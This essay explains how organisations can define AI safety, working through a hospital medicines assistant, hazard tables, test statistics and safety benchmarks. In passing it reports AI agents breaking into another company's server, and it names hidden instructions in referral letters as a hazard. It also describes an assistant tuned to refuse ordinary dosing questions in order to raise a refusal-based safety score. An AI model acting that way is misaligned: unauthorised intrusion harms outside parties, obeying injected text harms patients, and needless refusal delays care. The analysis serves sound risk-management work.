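Khlaaf and Myers West use Guide 51's definition of safety to argue that safety depends on context. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and no authority certifies vehicles in general. Similarly, a general test of a model's chemistry knowledge is very weak evidence of how often the school's tutor will mislead 14-year-olds who are working with acid.

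They make a similar complaint about "safety cases". In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. The acceptable level of risk comes first, and the safety case then has to show that the system meets it. An older version of Google DeepMind's framework instead used a safety case to help set that level.

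Their most important complaint concerns who decides how much risk is acceptable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr believed that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate risks and society should decide which to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

The frontier frameworks use figures such as "thousands of deaths" to define which disasters count as severe, but these figures don't set an acceptable probability for such a disaster. If an event would kill 1,000 people, a yearly chance of 1 in 100 means ten expected deaths a year, while a chance of 1 in a million means 0.001. A developer could accept either probability without changing its definition of severe harm.

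It is harder to show that developers have weakened any thresholds, because general-purpose models had no earlier numerical limits. Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about military and critical systems, where strict limits already exist. At the highest safety integrity level, for example, a protective function may fail at most once in 10,000 demands, and a general benchmark can't show that a model is that reliable. If a defence ministry accepted the benchmark anyway, it would be lowering its standard.

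The companies' own rules provide mixed evidence. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk", whereas the 2025 framework allows it to release High models with safeguards. The old rule applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the change may be smaller than it sounds. Some of the experts Fortune described praised the clearer risk categories, while others voiced concern.

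OpenAI's Astra model is the clearest example. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that the company's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and described stronger safeguards for its release.

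OpenAI may well have followed its rules, since they permit a release once the safeguards are good enough. But OpenAI wrote the rules, chose the safeguards and judged whether they were good enough. Its leadership can also reject its safety advisers' recommendations, although a board committee oversees these decisions. Astra is therefore better evidence for the complaint about who decides than for the claim that thresholds have become weaker.

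### Models without a single context

The main reply to Khlaaf and Myers West is that a general-purpose model has no single context to assess. The model behind the chemistry tutor also writes software and answers medical questions, and it may receive a request from someone planning an attack. The school's assessment of its tutor would not cover that request. Even if every company that built on the model assessed its own product perfectly, all of their assessments could miss the attack.

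Somebody therefore has to examine what the model can do for anyone who gains access to it, and the developer is in the best position to start. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards developers build and how they test them, while the danger of losing control depends partly on how carefully they train a model. A school can't change the safeguards, the testing or the training.

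Khlaaf and Myers West answer that misuse is an old problem, familiar from nuclear technology and ordinary software, and that it differs from the hazards safety engineers study. This seems too strict, since Guide 51 itself requires drafters to consider foreseeable misuse, though perhaps not attacks. Khlaaf and Myers West also describe worries about autonomous models as speculative, a view that was easier to defend in 2025 than after the break-ins of 2026.

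Another reply is that these models could cause harms for which there is no accident data. OpenAI includes this idea in its "net new" criterion and notes that such risks may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. Calculating a failure rate for attacks with AI-designed weapons would require waiting for the first few to happen, which nobody should do.

But this doesn't excuse developers from estimating the risk. Nuclear engineers also had to judge the chance of accidents that had never happened, and they did it partly by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. OpenAI reports that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If it can do that, it could also publish the probability it is willing to accept, and others could then debate it.

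Safety engineering also has a method for products without a known context. A supplier can develop a chip before it knows which car will use it, as long as it states its assumptions about the car and the carmaker later checks them. A model developer could similarly state, for example, that it tested the model's chemistry advice for adults with laboratory training. The school would then see that the assumption doesn't fit its pupils.

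Some developers are already moving in this direction. Anthropic's risk report sets out its case about misalignment in numbered claims and sub-claims, much like the assurance arguments in ISO/PAS 8800. However, its headings use phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", and two readers could easily take the same phrase to mean different probabilities. Pistillo also recommends that developers include safety cases in their frameworks and update them as the evidence changes.

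The reply is convincing about which harms a developer should examine, but it doesn't establish who should decide how much risk is tolerable. California and New York define which disasters count but set no limit on how likely one may be, and the EU code leaves developers to propose their own criteria. The school would have to set its own limit on dangerous laboratory advice from its tutor and test the tutor with the kinds of questions its pupils ask.

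## How to adopt a definition and put it into practice

A hospital that buys an AI assistant, like the school with its chemistry tutor, has to work out what safety means for its own use. Suppose the assistant answers nurses' questions about medicines. It reads the patient's record and the hospital's medicines guide and suggests a dose, but it can't order drugs. A software company built it on a frontier developer's general-purpose model.

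The hospital could adopt a definition in nine steps:

1. List the laws and contracts that already bind it.
2. Shortlist a few definitions.
3. Apply each definition to the same cases.
4. Write a scope statement.
5. List the hazards that could lead to each included harm.
6. Set a tolerable level for each hazard.
7. Give each hazard an owner and a test.
8. Assign every excluded harm to another policy.
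9. Decide what will trigger a review.

The hospital can return to an earlier step whenever it learns something new, except that it should set the tolerable levels before anyone sees the test results. Otherwise, people will be tempted to accept whatever failure rate the tests find.

### Laws and contracts

The hospital can't escape a legal duty by leaving it out of a definition, so it should first list its legal duties and the date each one starts. These dates can change. In June, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported a delay to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Organisations that deploy chatbots still had to tell customers about them from August.

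The model's developer has other duties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The hospital can't use these powers itself, but it can ask its supplier whether the AI Office has requested any changes to the model.

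The new powers don't provide a ready-made definition either. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that developers still partly set the criteria by which the office judges them. Developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. The hospital could do something similar by asking the supplier for its answers on these three points and recording them on one page with its own.

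The contract's definition of "safety incidents" can limit what the supplier has to tell the hospital. If it covers only injuries, the supplier doesn't have to report a wrong dose that a nurse at another hospital noticed in time. If the hospital wants to know about near misses, it should negotiate that before signing.

### Five cases under five definitions

Two or three definitions are enough for a shortlist. The hospital can leave out ISO/PAS 8800, which applies only to road vehicles and is in the table for comparison. The other four definitions come from Guide 51 (tolerable risk), the NIST framework, the Japanese guide and OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*.

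The facts of each case have to be specific, or people will imagine different events and disagree for that reason alone:

- **Missed animal:** A car's camera misses a deer, and the crash injures a passenger.
- **Wrong dose:** A hospital assistant suggests ten times the correct dose, and the patient becomes ill.
- **Biased hiring:** A CV-screening tool ranks women lower for being women.
- **Stolen weights:** A thief copies a model's weights but hasn't used them yet.
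- **Agent break-in:** An AI agent breaks into another company's server and reads files, but damages nothing.

| Case | Tolerable risk (Guide 51) | NIST framework | ISO/PAS 8800 | Japanese guide | OpenAI *Preparedness Framework* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed animal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wrong dose | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Biased hiring | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Stolen weights | Only if injury or damage could follow | Only if the theft puts people, property or the environment in danger | No | Yes | Only if severe harm could follow |
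| Agent break-in | Only if injury or damage could follow | Only if the break-in puts people, property or the environment in danger | No | Yes | Only if severe harm could follow |

The Japanese guide covers all five cases, but not equally well. The deer crash fits its definition because the safety element includes bodily injury, but a carmaker would get little help from the evaluation checks, which the institute wrote mainly for language models.

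The "yes" for the hiring case also needs qualifying. The Japan AI Safety Institute's slides for companies, *Introduction to "Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety"*, give a hiring system that favoured men as their first example of a serious AI incident. But the 2025 edition of the guide concentrates on end users, so a company that chose it because of this example would have to add its own check for applicants.

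OpenAI's framework isn't unusual in leaving out biased hiring. The EU code for general-purpose models mentions fundamental rights among the kinds of risk that may be systemic, but *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) finds that the code's four specified risks refer to these rights only to a very limited extent, under harmful manipulation. During the negotiations, people disagreed about whether to concentrate on extreme risks or give equal attention to harms more likely to happen now. The second option would have made costs harder for developers to calculate.

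Copying stolen weights leaves the original intact, so calling the theft property damage seems strained. A lawyer might still argue it, but the hospital can settle the matter with one line in its scope statement.

Guide 51 and the NIST wording lead to much the same answers in all five cases, so these cases don't help the hospital choose between them. It needs a sixth case on which they differ, such as a near miss in which a nurse notices the wrong dose before giving it. The most useful cases are those where the shortlisted definitions lead to different answers, and an organisation's own incident log is a good place to find them.

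Two people should classify the cases separately and then compare their answers. If they disagree on six of 20 cases, the wording is too vague for a nurse to apply on a night shift.

The hospital should also record whether the law requires a report in each case, because the law may not cover the same cases as its definition. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was reportable under the AI Act, but that future incidents may not be. A company that used the law's reporting rules as its definition could therefore fail to count a similar break-in as a safety problem.

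### A scope statement for the hospital

Suppose the hospital chooses the Guide 51 definition, because it covers wrong doses and makes somebody decide how much risk is acceptable. It also decides to log near misses. Its scope statement could look like this:

| Part | Hospital's text |
|---|---|
| Document | Ward medicines assistant, scope statement, version 1.0, 5 December 2026 |
| Definition | Safety means freedom from intolerable risk of the harms listed below. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Adapted from ISO/IEC Guide 51:2014. |
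| System | The model and its instructions, the medicines guide, the patient records it reads, the screen, and the way nurses use the answers |
| Conditions of use | Adult wards, questions in English. The assistant suggests; a nurse or doctor decides. |
| Harms included | Death, injury or illness of patients or staff, including harm from late treatment |
| Causes included | Faults, limits of the model, predictable mistakes by staff, and attacks that could change an answer |
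| Near misses | Staff report any answer that could have caused an included harm, even if nobody followed it. |
| Harms excluded | Leaked records (privacy policy); unfair treatment that affects nobody's health (equality policy); wasted time or money (IT service policy) |
| Tolerable levels | See the hazard table, which the hospital board approves |
| Review | Every 12 months, or sooner if one of the listed triggers occurs |

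The word "adapted" is there because the hospital left out damage to property and the environment, which Guide 51 includes. An assistant that only displays text is unlikely to cause either. The hospital would have to reconsider the omission if it connected the assistant to a pump or a medicine cabinet.

The exclusion of unfair treatment is narrow. If the assistant suggests wrong doses more often for patients from one ethnic group, those errors can make the patients ill, so they count as a safety problem under this statement. The equality policy would cover an assistant that was only ruder to those patients.

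Stating the conditions of use doesn't protect anyone by itself. A nurse who moves to the children's ward for a night will probably try the assistant there, since she has used it all week. Guide 51 would treat this as reasonably foreseeable misuse, so the hospital has to block the assistant on that ward or test it with children's doses.

A hospital that follows ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, already has a place for the scope statement. A management system is the set of policies, roles and checks an organisation uses to run part of its work. In *ISO/IEC 42001*, Saxton (2026) summarises two of the standard's early clauses as understanding the organisation's context and identifying interested parties and their requirements. This largely matches the list of laws and contracts.

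Clause 5.2 then calls for top management to establish an AI policy. According to the training firm Audit Workshop's *ISO 42001 Clause 5.2* (2026), this policy should suit the organisation's purpose, provide a framework for its AI objectives and include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. A company could do all this without defining AI safety, so a buyer who receives an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should also ask for the policy and scope statement.

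### Hazards, levels and tests

"Illness of patients" is too general to test, so the hospital has to work out what the assistant could do that would make a patient ill. Its pharmacists and nurses are likely to be better at this than its software engineers. The hospital then sets a tolerable level for each hazard and assigns it an owner and a test. The levels given here are invented.

| Harm | Hazard | Tolerable level | Owner | Test |
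|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | The assistant suggests a dose that could kill or permanently injure the patient | 1 in 10,000 conversations | Chief pharmacist | Questions with known answers, including misspelt drug names |
| Allergic reaction | The assistant overlooks an allergy in the record | 1 in 10,000 conversations about patients with allergies | Chief pharmacist | Records that mention the allergy in an unusual place |
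| Late treatment | The assistant tells a nurse that an urgent symptom can wait | 1 in 5,000 conversations about symptoms | Director of nursing | Past cases in which the outcome is known |
| Any of these | Hidden text in a referral letter changes the answer | No success by skilled testers in five days | Head of IT security | Letters with hidden instructions |

The last level is an amount of effort instead of a rate, because the hospital can't predict how often attackers will try.

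Singapore's AI Verify framework has a good format for filling in such a table. Its 11 principles list safety, security, robustness and fairness separately. Each checklist item gives the desired outcome, the steps for achieving it and the documents or measurements that would prove the steps were taken. For the allergy hazard, the outcome might be that the assistant mentions every recorded allergy. One step would be to make it search the whole record, and the evidence would be dated test results.

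The tolerable level is the hardest part to fill in. The hospital can start from the current error rate. If nurses without the assistant choose a dangerous dose once in 5,000 decisions (an invented figure), a limit of 1 in 10,000 would require the assistant to err half as often. The comparison is fair only if the hospital measures both rates at the same point, either before or after the usual double check. Patients may also tolerate fewer mistakes from software than from a tired nurse, so the hospital should ask some of them.

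An organisation should not use a satisfaction survey to check whether its AI system is safe, because people can feel comfortable with an unsafe system. For example, 95% of nurses could feel comfortable with an assistant that regularly overlooks allergies. In slides from June 2025, the Japan AI Safety Institute distinguishes *anzen*, which it defines with the Guide 51 wording, from *anshin*, which means freedom from worry and is largely subjective. The institute wants companies to provide both, and *anshin* depends partly on giving people the information they need.

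### What 1,500 clean tests prove

Citadel AI, a Japanese company that sells AI testing software, reported at a symposium in October 2025 that companies can't tell how much testing is enough. For a simple failure rate, the tolerable level largely determines how much is needed.

Suppose the supplier has run 1,500 test conversations without a critical failure, meaning an answer that could kill or permanently injure a patient if a nurse followed it. Suppose also that the tests were independent and representative of real conversations. If the true failure rate were 0.2%, each test would have a 99.8% chance of passing, and the chance of all 1,500 passing would be 0.998^1500, or about 5%.

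An assistant with a critical failure rate of 0.2% would therefore get a perfect score about one time in 20. At the usual 95% confidence level, the hospital can rule out rates above roughly 0.2%, but not lower rates. A rate of 0.2% would mean 20 critical failures in 10,000 conversations.

As a shortcut, when nothing fails in *n* tests, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by *n*.

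| Tests with no critical failure | Highest rate still possible at 95% confidence | Failures in 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | About 2% | 200 |
| 1,500 | About 0.2% | 20 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the figure in the table, or even zero. But the hospital set a limit of 1 in 10,000, and 1,500 tests can't show that the assistant meets it. That would take about 30,000 tests without a critical failure. If a pharmacist needed five minutes to check each answer, the work would take 2,500 hours.

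One critical failure in the 1,500 tests would raise the highest plausible rate to about 0.32%, or 32 in 10,000 conversations. If the supplier wrote 150 questions and reworded each one ten times, the 1,500 tests could provide little more evidence than 150 would.

The hospital could avoid 2,500 hours of checking by having the assistant quote the dose from the medicines guide instead of composing an answer, which follows Guide 51's rule of changing the design first. Or it could add a simple program that blocks doses above the guide's maximum. If this program caught 95% of the assistant's critical errors, the 20 possible failures would fall to one. The hospital would have to measure this rate on errors the assistant actually makes, since a maximum-dose check won't detect a dangerously low dose or the wrong drug.

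The hospital could also change the limit to 1 in 500, which the existing 1,500 tests would support. This would be legitimate if the board had a reason, other than already having those tests, to accept up to 20 dangerous answers in every 10,000 conversations.

### Who is responsible for what

Credo AI's glossary calls AI safety "a shared responsibility" that involves developers, lawyers, product owners and executives. The work is shared, but a nurse who finds a dangerous answer from the assistant on a Friday night needs to know who can switch it off. Audit Workshop's *ISO 42001 Clause 5.3* (2026), on the clause about roles and authorities, warns that even a carefully designed governance framework fails in practice without clear ownership.

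Commitment 8 of the EU code for general-purpose models gives a more useful division of who at a developer manages systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the wording, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and recommends what developers should do first. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which sets out four responsibilities, because developers most need clarification there.

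The code doesn't apply to hospitals, but the four responsibilities translate fairly easily:

| Responsibility in the code | Who might have it in the hospital | Example of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | A committee of the board | Approves the tolerable levels and asks whether the process works |
| Risk ownership | The chief pharmacist, for wrong doses | Decides on safeguards and can suspend the assistant |
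| Risk support and monitoring | A clinical safety officer | Helps design the tests and tracks reports from the wards |
| Risk assurance | Internal audit or an outside reviewer | Checks the evidence and reports to the board |

The hospital should assign ownership and assurance to different people. If the chief pharmacist both chooses the safeguards and certifies that they work, the board has only one person's opinion. In a small clinic, where one doctor may do everything else, a colleague from another clinic could do the checking.

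Measure 8.2 requires developers to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This is easy to neglect. For example, a chief pharmacist who is responsible for a hazard can't manage it properly without access to the assistant's logs and money for tests.

Measure 8.3 calls for a healthy risk culture, in which the people responsible take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk. The hospital could start by making sure nurses who report near misses don't get into trouble for having asked the assistant.

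The Commission's study also notes that developers must describe the allocation in their safety frameworks. A hospital can similarly put job titles in its hazard table, with a deputy for each, so that someone is still responsible when a staff member leaves.

**Responsibilities outside the hospital.** Japan's *AI Guidelines for Business* distinguish companies that develop models, providers that build them into services, and businesses that use the services. In this example, these are the frontier developer, the software company and the hospital. If the hospital built its own assistant on the developer's model, it would also become a provider. The Japan AI Safety Institute tells providers that they need safety measures even when the model comes from another company.

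The hospital's contract should divide the hazards in the same way. The software company can test whether the assistant finds allergies in a record, but only the hospital can find out whether nurses read the warning. Some hazards involve both, such as a warning that nurses have to scroll down to see, and the contract still needs to make one of them responsible for each.

### Excluded harms and reviews

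Each harm that the scope statement excludes still needs a policy and a person responsible for it, or nobody will deal with it. The hospital can check this by going back to its test cases and finding who would handle each excluded one. A leaked patient record, for example, goes to the data protection officer, and bias in the hospital's own recruitment software goes to human resources. If nobody will accept a case, that kind of harm is not covered.

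Responsibility for the theft of a model's weights is a little harder to assign, because the developer holds the weights. The developer's security team should deal with the theft, but the hospital's head of IT security still needs to hear about it, because someone with a copy of the model could practise attacks on it before trying them on the hospital.

Some incidents will fall under two policies. An attacker who alters patient records has breached privacy and may also have changed the doses the assistant suggests. A simple rule is that the safety owner leads until somebody has ruled out harm to patients.

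The last step is to decide in advance what would make the hospital reopen the definition, the levels or the tests:

- The supplier changes the model, its instructions or the medicines guide.
- The hospital gives the assistant new users, new wards or new powers.
- A dangerous answer harms a patient.
- Staff report four or more critical failures in one month.
- A relevant law, contract or cited standard changes.
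- Twelve months have passed since the last review.

The fourth trigger comes from a short calculation. At 10,000 conversations a month, an assistant that exactly met the limit of 1 in 10,000 would produce an average of one critical failure a month. It would produce two or more by chance in about 26% of months, so with a trigger of two, the committee would meet unnecessarily about every four months. It would produce four or more in only about 2% of months. But the trigger works only if staff notice and report the failures. If they report only half, a true rate of twice the limit will look acceptable.

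New powers deserve particular attention. Suppose the hospital later lets the assistant order drugs as well as suggest doses. Even if the model hasn't changed, a wrong answer could now reach the pharmacy without a nurse reading it.

Many organisations have yet to examine this kind of change thoroughly. In *Governing agentic AI*, Russo and Choi (2026) looked at 31 organisations that had reported on their AI practices. Of the 26 that build or deploy agents, 20 described specific ways to identify risks from agents, but only eight described assessments of the whole system, including the agent's tools, data, memory and connections. One organisation taking this wider view, a micro-enterprise, asks what each tool "could do without human action". The hospital could ask its supplier the same question before every update.

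### Documented adoptions

The figures on agents come from the OECD's Hiroshima reporting framework, probably the best public collection of organisations' accounts of how they manage AI risks. The OECD created it at the G7's request so that organisations could voluntarily report how they follow the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI. In *Inside AI risk management*, Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo (2026) count 25 reports published in 2025 and 31 submitted between June and September 2026, after the OECD simplified the form. The OECD will use reports submitted by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis.

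The first version of the HAIP reporting framework had 39 questions in seven sections, according to Brookings' *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). An annex to the report lists 24 of the 2025 submissions, which range from 9 to 60 pages. Anthropic submitted 10 pages and a preparatory school in South Korea submitted 14.

Readers should be careful when comparing the reports. An OECD post, also called *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, notes that organisations often use words such as "safety" and "robustness" differently, and suggests a shared glossary. Organisations also write the reports themselves, so the reports are evidence of what an organisation says it does.

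The Japanese telecoms company KDDI describes a fairly complete process in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). It classifies risks by use case, drawing on its own AI principles, Japan's business guidelines, the EU's AI Act and the NIST framework. Staff go through a checklist of concrete risks while planning a system, and KDDI gives them example test methods for each item. Internal auditors then interview the staff about their answers. KDDI tests systems in an environment separate from its commercial one and can consult outside experts through an advisory board.

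The hospital could copy the checklist almost directly. But KDDI's answers on risk and governance don't define AI safety, and its sources differ on what the term covers. For example, the Japanese guidelines and the AI Act both address unfair hiring, while the NIST framework's definition of safety leaves it out. KDDI says its internal rules include quantitative and qualitative criteria but doesn't give the figures, so an outsider can't tell how much risk it tolerates.

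KDDI's review rules also vary in strength. It reviews its security measures at least once a year, but revises its AI principles "as necessary", which is much harder to check.

**NTT.** NTT, another Japanese telecoms group, classifies uses of AI as prohibited, high risk or limited risk. Each AI project's manager and the company's AI risk management officer both assess the risk. The officer's assessment is valuable because a project manager usually wants the project to go ahead.

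In explaining the purpose, NTT describes the risks to manage as possible fines, breaches of contract, and social and ethical criticism, among others. The weakness is that these examples are all harms to NTT. A hospital that used the same list would record an overdose as a possible lawsuit, and might rate it as a small risk if the patient had no family who could sue. NTT's assessors may well consider injuries too, but the hospital's list should name them.

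The clearest example of adopting a definition comes from the body that wrote it, the Japan AI Safety Institute. Its *Vision Paper* bases its use of "AI Safety" on the institute's evaluation guide and names the September 2024 edition. Naming the edition is good practice because the institute has since revised the guide. A company that copied the reference today would miss the checks for agents that the institute added in July 2026.

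**Companies in the NEDO project.** NEDO, a Japanese public research agency, commissioned Citadel AI to study how companies use generative AI safely. The study produced a practical guide with case studies, published in April 2026. Citadel AI interviewed more than 20 companies for it, according to Washinmura's *Report on the Results of the NEDO Project* (2026), an AI-generated summary. The wider project also produced safety evaluation methods for healthcare and daily life (Washinmura, *An AI Safety Foundation to Support Safe Collaboration Between Humans and AI*, 2026). The hospital would probably do best to start with the healthcare methods and use the company guide to organise the work.

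The University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2026) divides AI governance into seven phases, each with a purpose and responsible departments. It advises organisations to have phase 4 or 5 in place before they publish their own report using the OECD form.

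## How to check that tests and claims match the definition

The hospital's scope statement defines safety in terms of injury and illness, but its supplier may test for something else. Suppose the supplier's brochure claims a "98% safety score" for the medicines assistant because the model refused 980 of the 1,000 harmful requests the supplier sent it, such as a request for a way to poison a patient without leaving a trace.

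That is useful evidence about misuse, but the hospital is mainly worried about a nurse who asks a proper question and is told ten times the correct dose. None of the 1,000 requests tests for this, and an assistant that refused everything would score 100%. If the supplier makes the model more cautious to raise its score, the assistant may also refuse ordinary questions about morphine. This may delay a patient's treatment, which is one of the harms in the hospital's definition, so the assistant could become less safe as its safety score rises.

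A mismatch can also arise when a company tests a model but makes a claim about the whole product. The hospital's assistant includes a search tool that finds the patient's record. If an update makes the tool open the record of another patient with the same surname, the model's score stays the same but the doses may be wrong.

Incident logs can have a similar problem. The hospital counts late treatment as a harm, but its reporting form might list only "wrong drug" and "wrong dose". After a year without reports of late treatment, the board might conclude that it never happens.

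### What 210 safety benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the results, used to compare systems. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 AI safety benchmarks. It defines AI safety broadly, as preventing or reducing harm from AI, so its sample includes tests for bias and privacy as well as tests of how systems handle dangerous requests.

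The researchers searched papers from a preprint library and from major conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, using "benchmark" together with words such as "safety", "fairness" or "red teaming". For each benchmark, they recorded which risks it covers, how it measures them and how its results relate to the real world, and a second researcher checked each classification. After 160 benchmarks, further batches showed no new patterns, but the researchers continued to 210 to make sure. The sample isn't random, and they advise readers to treat the exact counts as indicative.

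| Finding | Benchmarks out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Tests only known risks, in predefined ways | 170 |
| Relies mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates | 166 |
| Tests single exchanges instead of longer conversations | 143 |
| Bases its definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 |
| Gives a principled reason for those levels | 14 |

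Relying on pass-or-fail rates is a serious problem for anyone who uses Guide 51, which defines risk by severity as well as probability. Two assistants that each give ten wrong answers to 1,000 questions both score 99%, even if one recommends paracetamol slightly too early and the other recommends fatal doses.

Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations for people who design benchmarks:

1. State which risks the benchmark leaves out.
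2. Search for unfamiliar risks, for example with automated attacks and outside testers.
3. Include well-known machine learning problems that could cause harm, such as poor performance on data unlike the training data.
4. Adjust failure rates for how often each kind of request occurs in real use.
5. Justify any scale of severity.
6. Report the uncertainty, and add a safety margin before drawing conclusions about real use.
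7. Define each harm and state whose values the definition reflects.
8. Record the exact versions of the model, prompts and scoring rules.
9. Base the test questions on real use.
10. Keep revising the benchmark with help from the people affected.

Adjusting test results for real use can show large differences between harms with similar refusal rates. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, refused about 81% of test requests for sexual content and 85% of those involving violence or extremism. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, these two kinds of request made up about 5.9% and 0.8% of the total. On these figures, 100,000 real requests would lead to about 1,150 responses with sexual content and 120 with violence or extremism.

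One table in the paper swaps the refusal rates and results for these two categories, a mistake readers can detect by doing the multiplication. The method also assumes that the model handles real requests the same way as test requests, which is doubtful because benchmark designers often make test requests deliberately difficult.

The same study includes a small benchmark on American teenagers who ask chatbots about their mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time. But the researchers estimated that the potential harm was about 14 times as great for the GPT model, mainly because many more teenagers use ChatGPT. This estimate is rough because it depends on several assumptions about use, and the AI evaluator that scored the responses agreed exactly with an expert on only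 77% of a sample of 30.

Yu and colleagues also convert a failure rate into an expected cost. They imagine a platform that receives 3.65 million requests a year. About 1% of these try to get around the model's safeguards, and 0.6% of those attempts produce material that infringes copyright, or 219 responses a year. If 0.2% of these responses lead to legal action, at a typical cost of $31,591 per case, the platform can expect to pay about $14,000 a year. This estimate probably overstates the number of copyright cases, because it treats every attempt to get around the safeguards as a request for copyrighted material.

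The steps are useful, but they estimate what the platform can expect to pay. If the model copies an author's work and no one sues, the copying adds nothing to the total. An organisation that defines safety as preventing harm to other people should replace the legal costs with an estimate of that harm.

### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons has built a benchmark on a written standard that specifies which hazards count and which responses break its rules. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe version 1.0, which tests general-purpose chatbots in 12 hazard categories:

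- violent crime
- crime without violence
- sexual offences
- sexual exploitation of children
- weapons that kill indiscriminately
- self-harm and suicide
- hatred
- defamation
- breaches of privacy
- breaches of intellectual property rights
- sexual content
- specialised advice on elections, finance, health or law

Testers send the chatbot prompts designed to elicit dangerous, illegal or undesirable responses. A group of AI models then classifies each response as "violating" or "non-violating", and people check a small share of the results. The chatbot receives a grade for each hazard and an overall grade.

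To be graded "Excellent", a chatbot must give violating responses to fewer than 0.1% of prompts. The other grades depend on how the chatbot compares with a reference system based on existing models. The last column of the table assumes that the reference system gives violating responses to 2% of prompts, which is an invented figure.

| Grade | Rate of violating responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
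| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | Below 1% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Above 6% |

"Good" therefore means roughly as good as the reference system. A system can be rated "Good" without anyone deciding whether the reference system's failure rate is tolerable, so an organisation that follows Guide 51 still has to set its own limit.

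An overall grade can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose testers use 1,000 prompts in each of the 12 categories, and a chatbot gives violating responses to 100 prompts about self-harm and no others. Its overall violation rate is about 0.8%, or "Very Good" in this example, although it fails 10% of the self-harm prompts. A buyer should ask for the grades for the categories that matter to its users.

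The 12 categories overlap only partly with most definitions of AI safety. Guide 51's list of harms doesn't include defamation or breaches of copyright. The Japanese definition covers unfair hiring, but Ghosh and colleagues discuss bias as an additional hazard for future work. Version 1.0 also tests only text in American English, with one prompt and one response at a time, so it can't detect a chatbot that gives a sensible first answer but a dangerous one after 20 minutes of persuasion.

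The bigger gap for the hospital is that the prompts are designed to elicit bad behaviour, whereas its nurses ask legitimate questions, so an "Excellent" grade would be no evidence that the assistant gets doses right. Ghosh and colleagues warn that "no evaluation system can guarantee safety" and that the results apply only to specific hazards and uses.

The group behind the benchmark was called the AI Safety Working Group when it presented an early version in April 2024 (Mattson, 2024, *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*). By the launch of version 1.0 that December, it was called the AI Risk & Reliability working group (AIwire, 2024, *Shining a Light on AI Risks*).

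MLCommons' web pages for the group don't explain the change. On the older page, *AI Safety Working Group*, MLCommons hopes that benchmarks will help define "safer" as earlier ones helped define "faster". The newer page, *AI Risk & Reliability*, leaves this out but lists the same three chairs and the same four tasks, and still refers to "AI safety benchmarks". The new name suits the tests better, since they measure how reliably a chatbot avoids certain responses. But a buyer shouldn't infer from the name alone that the group has changed what it tests.

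### Whether tests of a model can establish safety

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) argues that safety belongs to a whole system, including its users, work instructions and organisational goals. He draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise when people, organisations and machines interact. Better test questions would not answer his objection. Tests of a model alone can measure its reliability, but Dobbe, following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, argues that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety.

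Model reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A reliable model can still do harm. For example, facial recognition may work perfectly for someone who wants to persecute a minority. The rest of the system can also make up for a model's mistakes. AI weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but crews receive new measurements and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather.

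The hospital could make its assistant more dangerous without changing the model. If managers are so pleased with the assistant that they stop requiring a second nurse to check each dose, an error that nurse would have noticed could reach a patient. No test of the model would reveal this risk.

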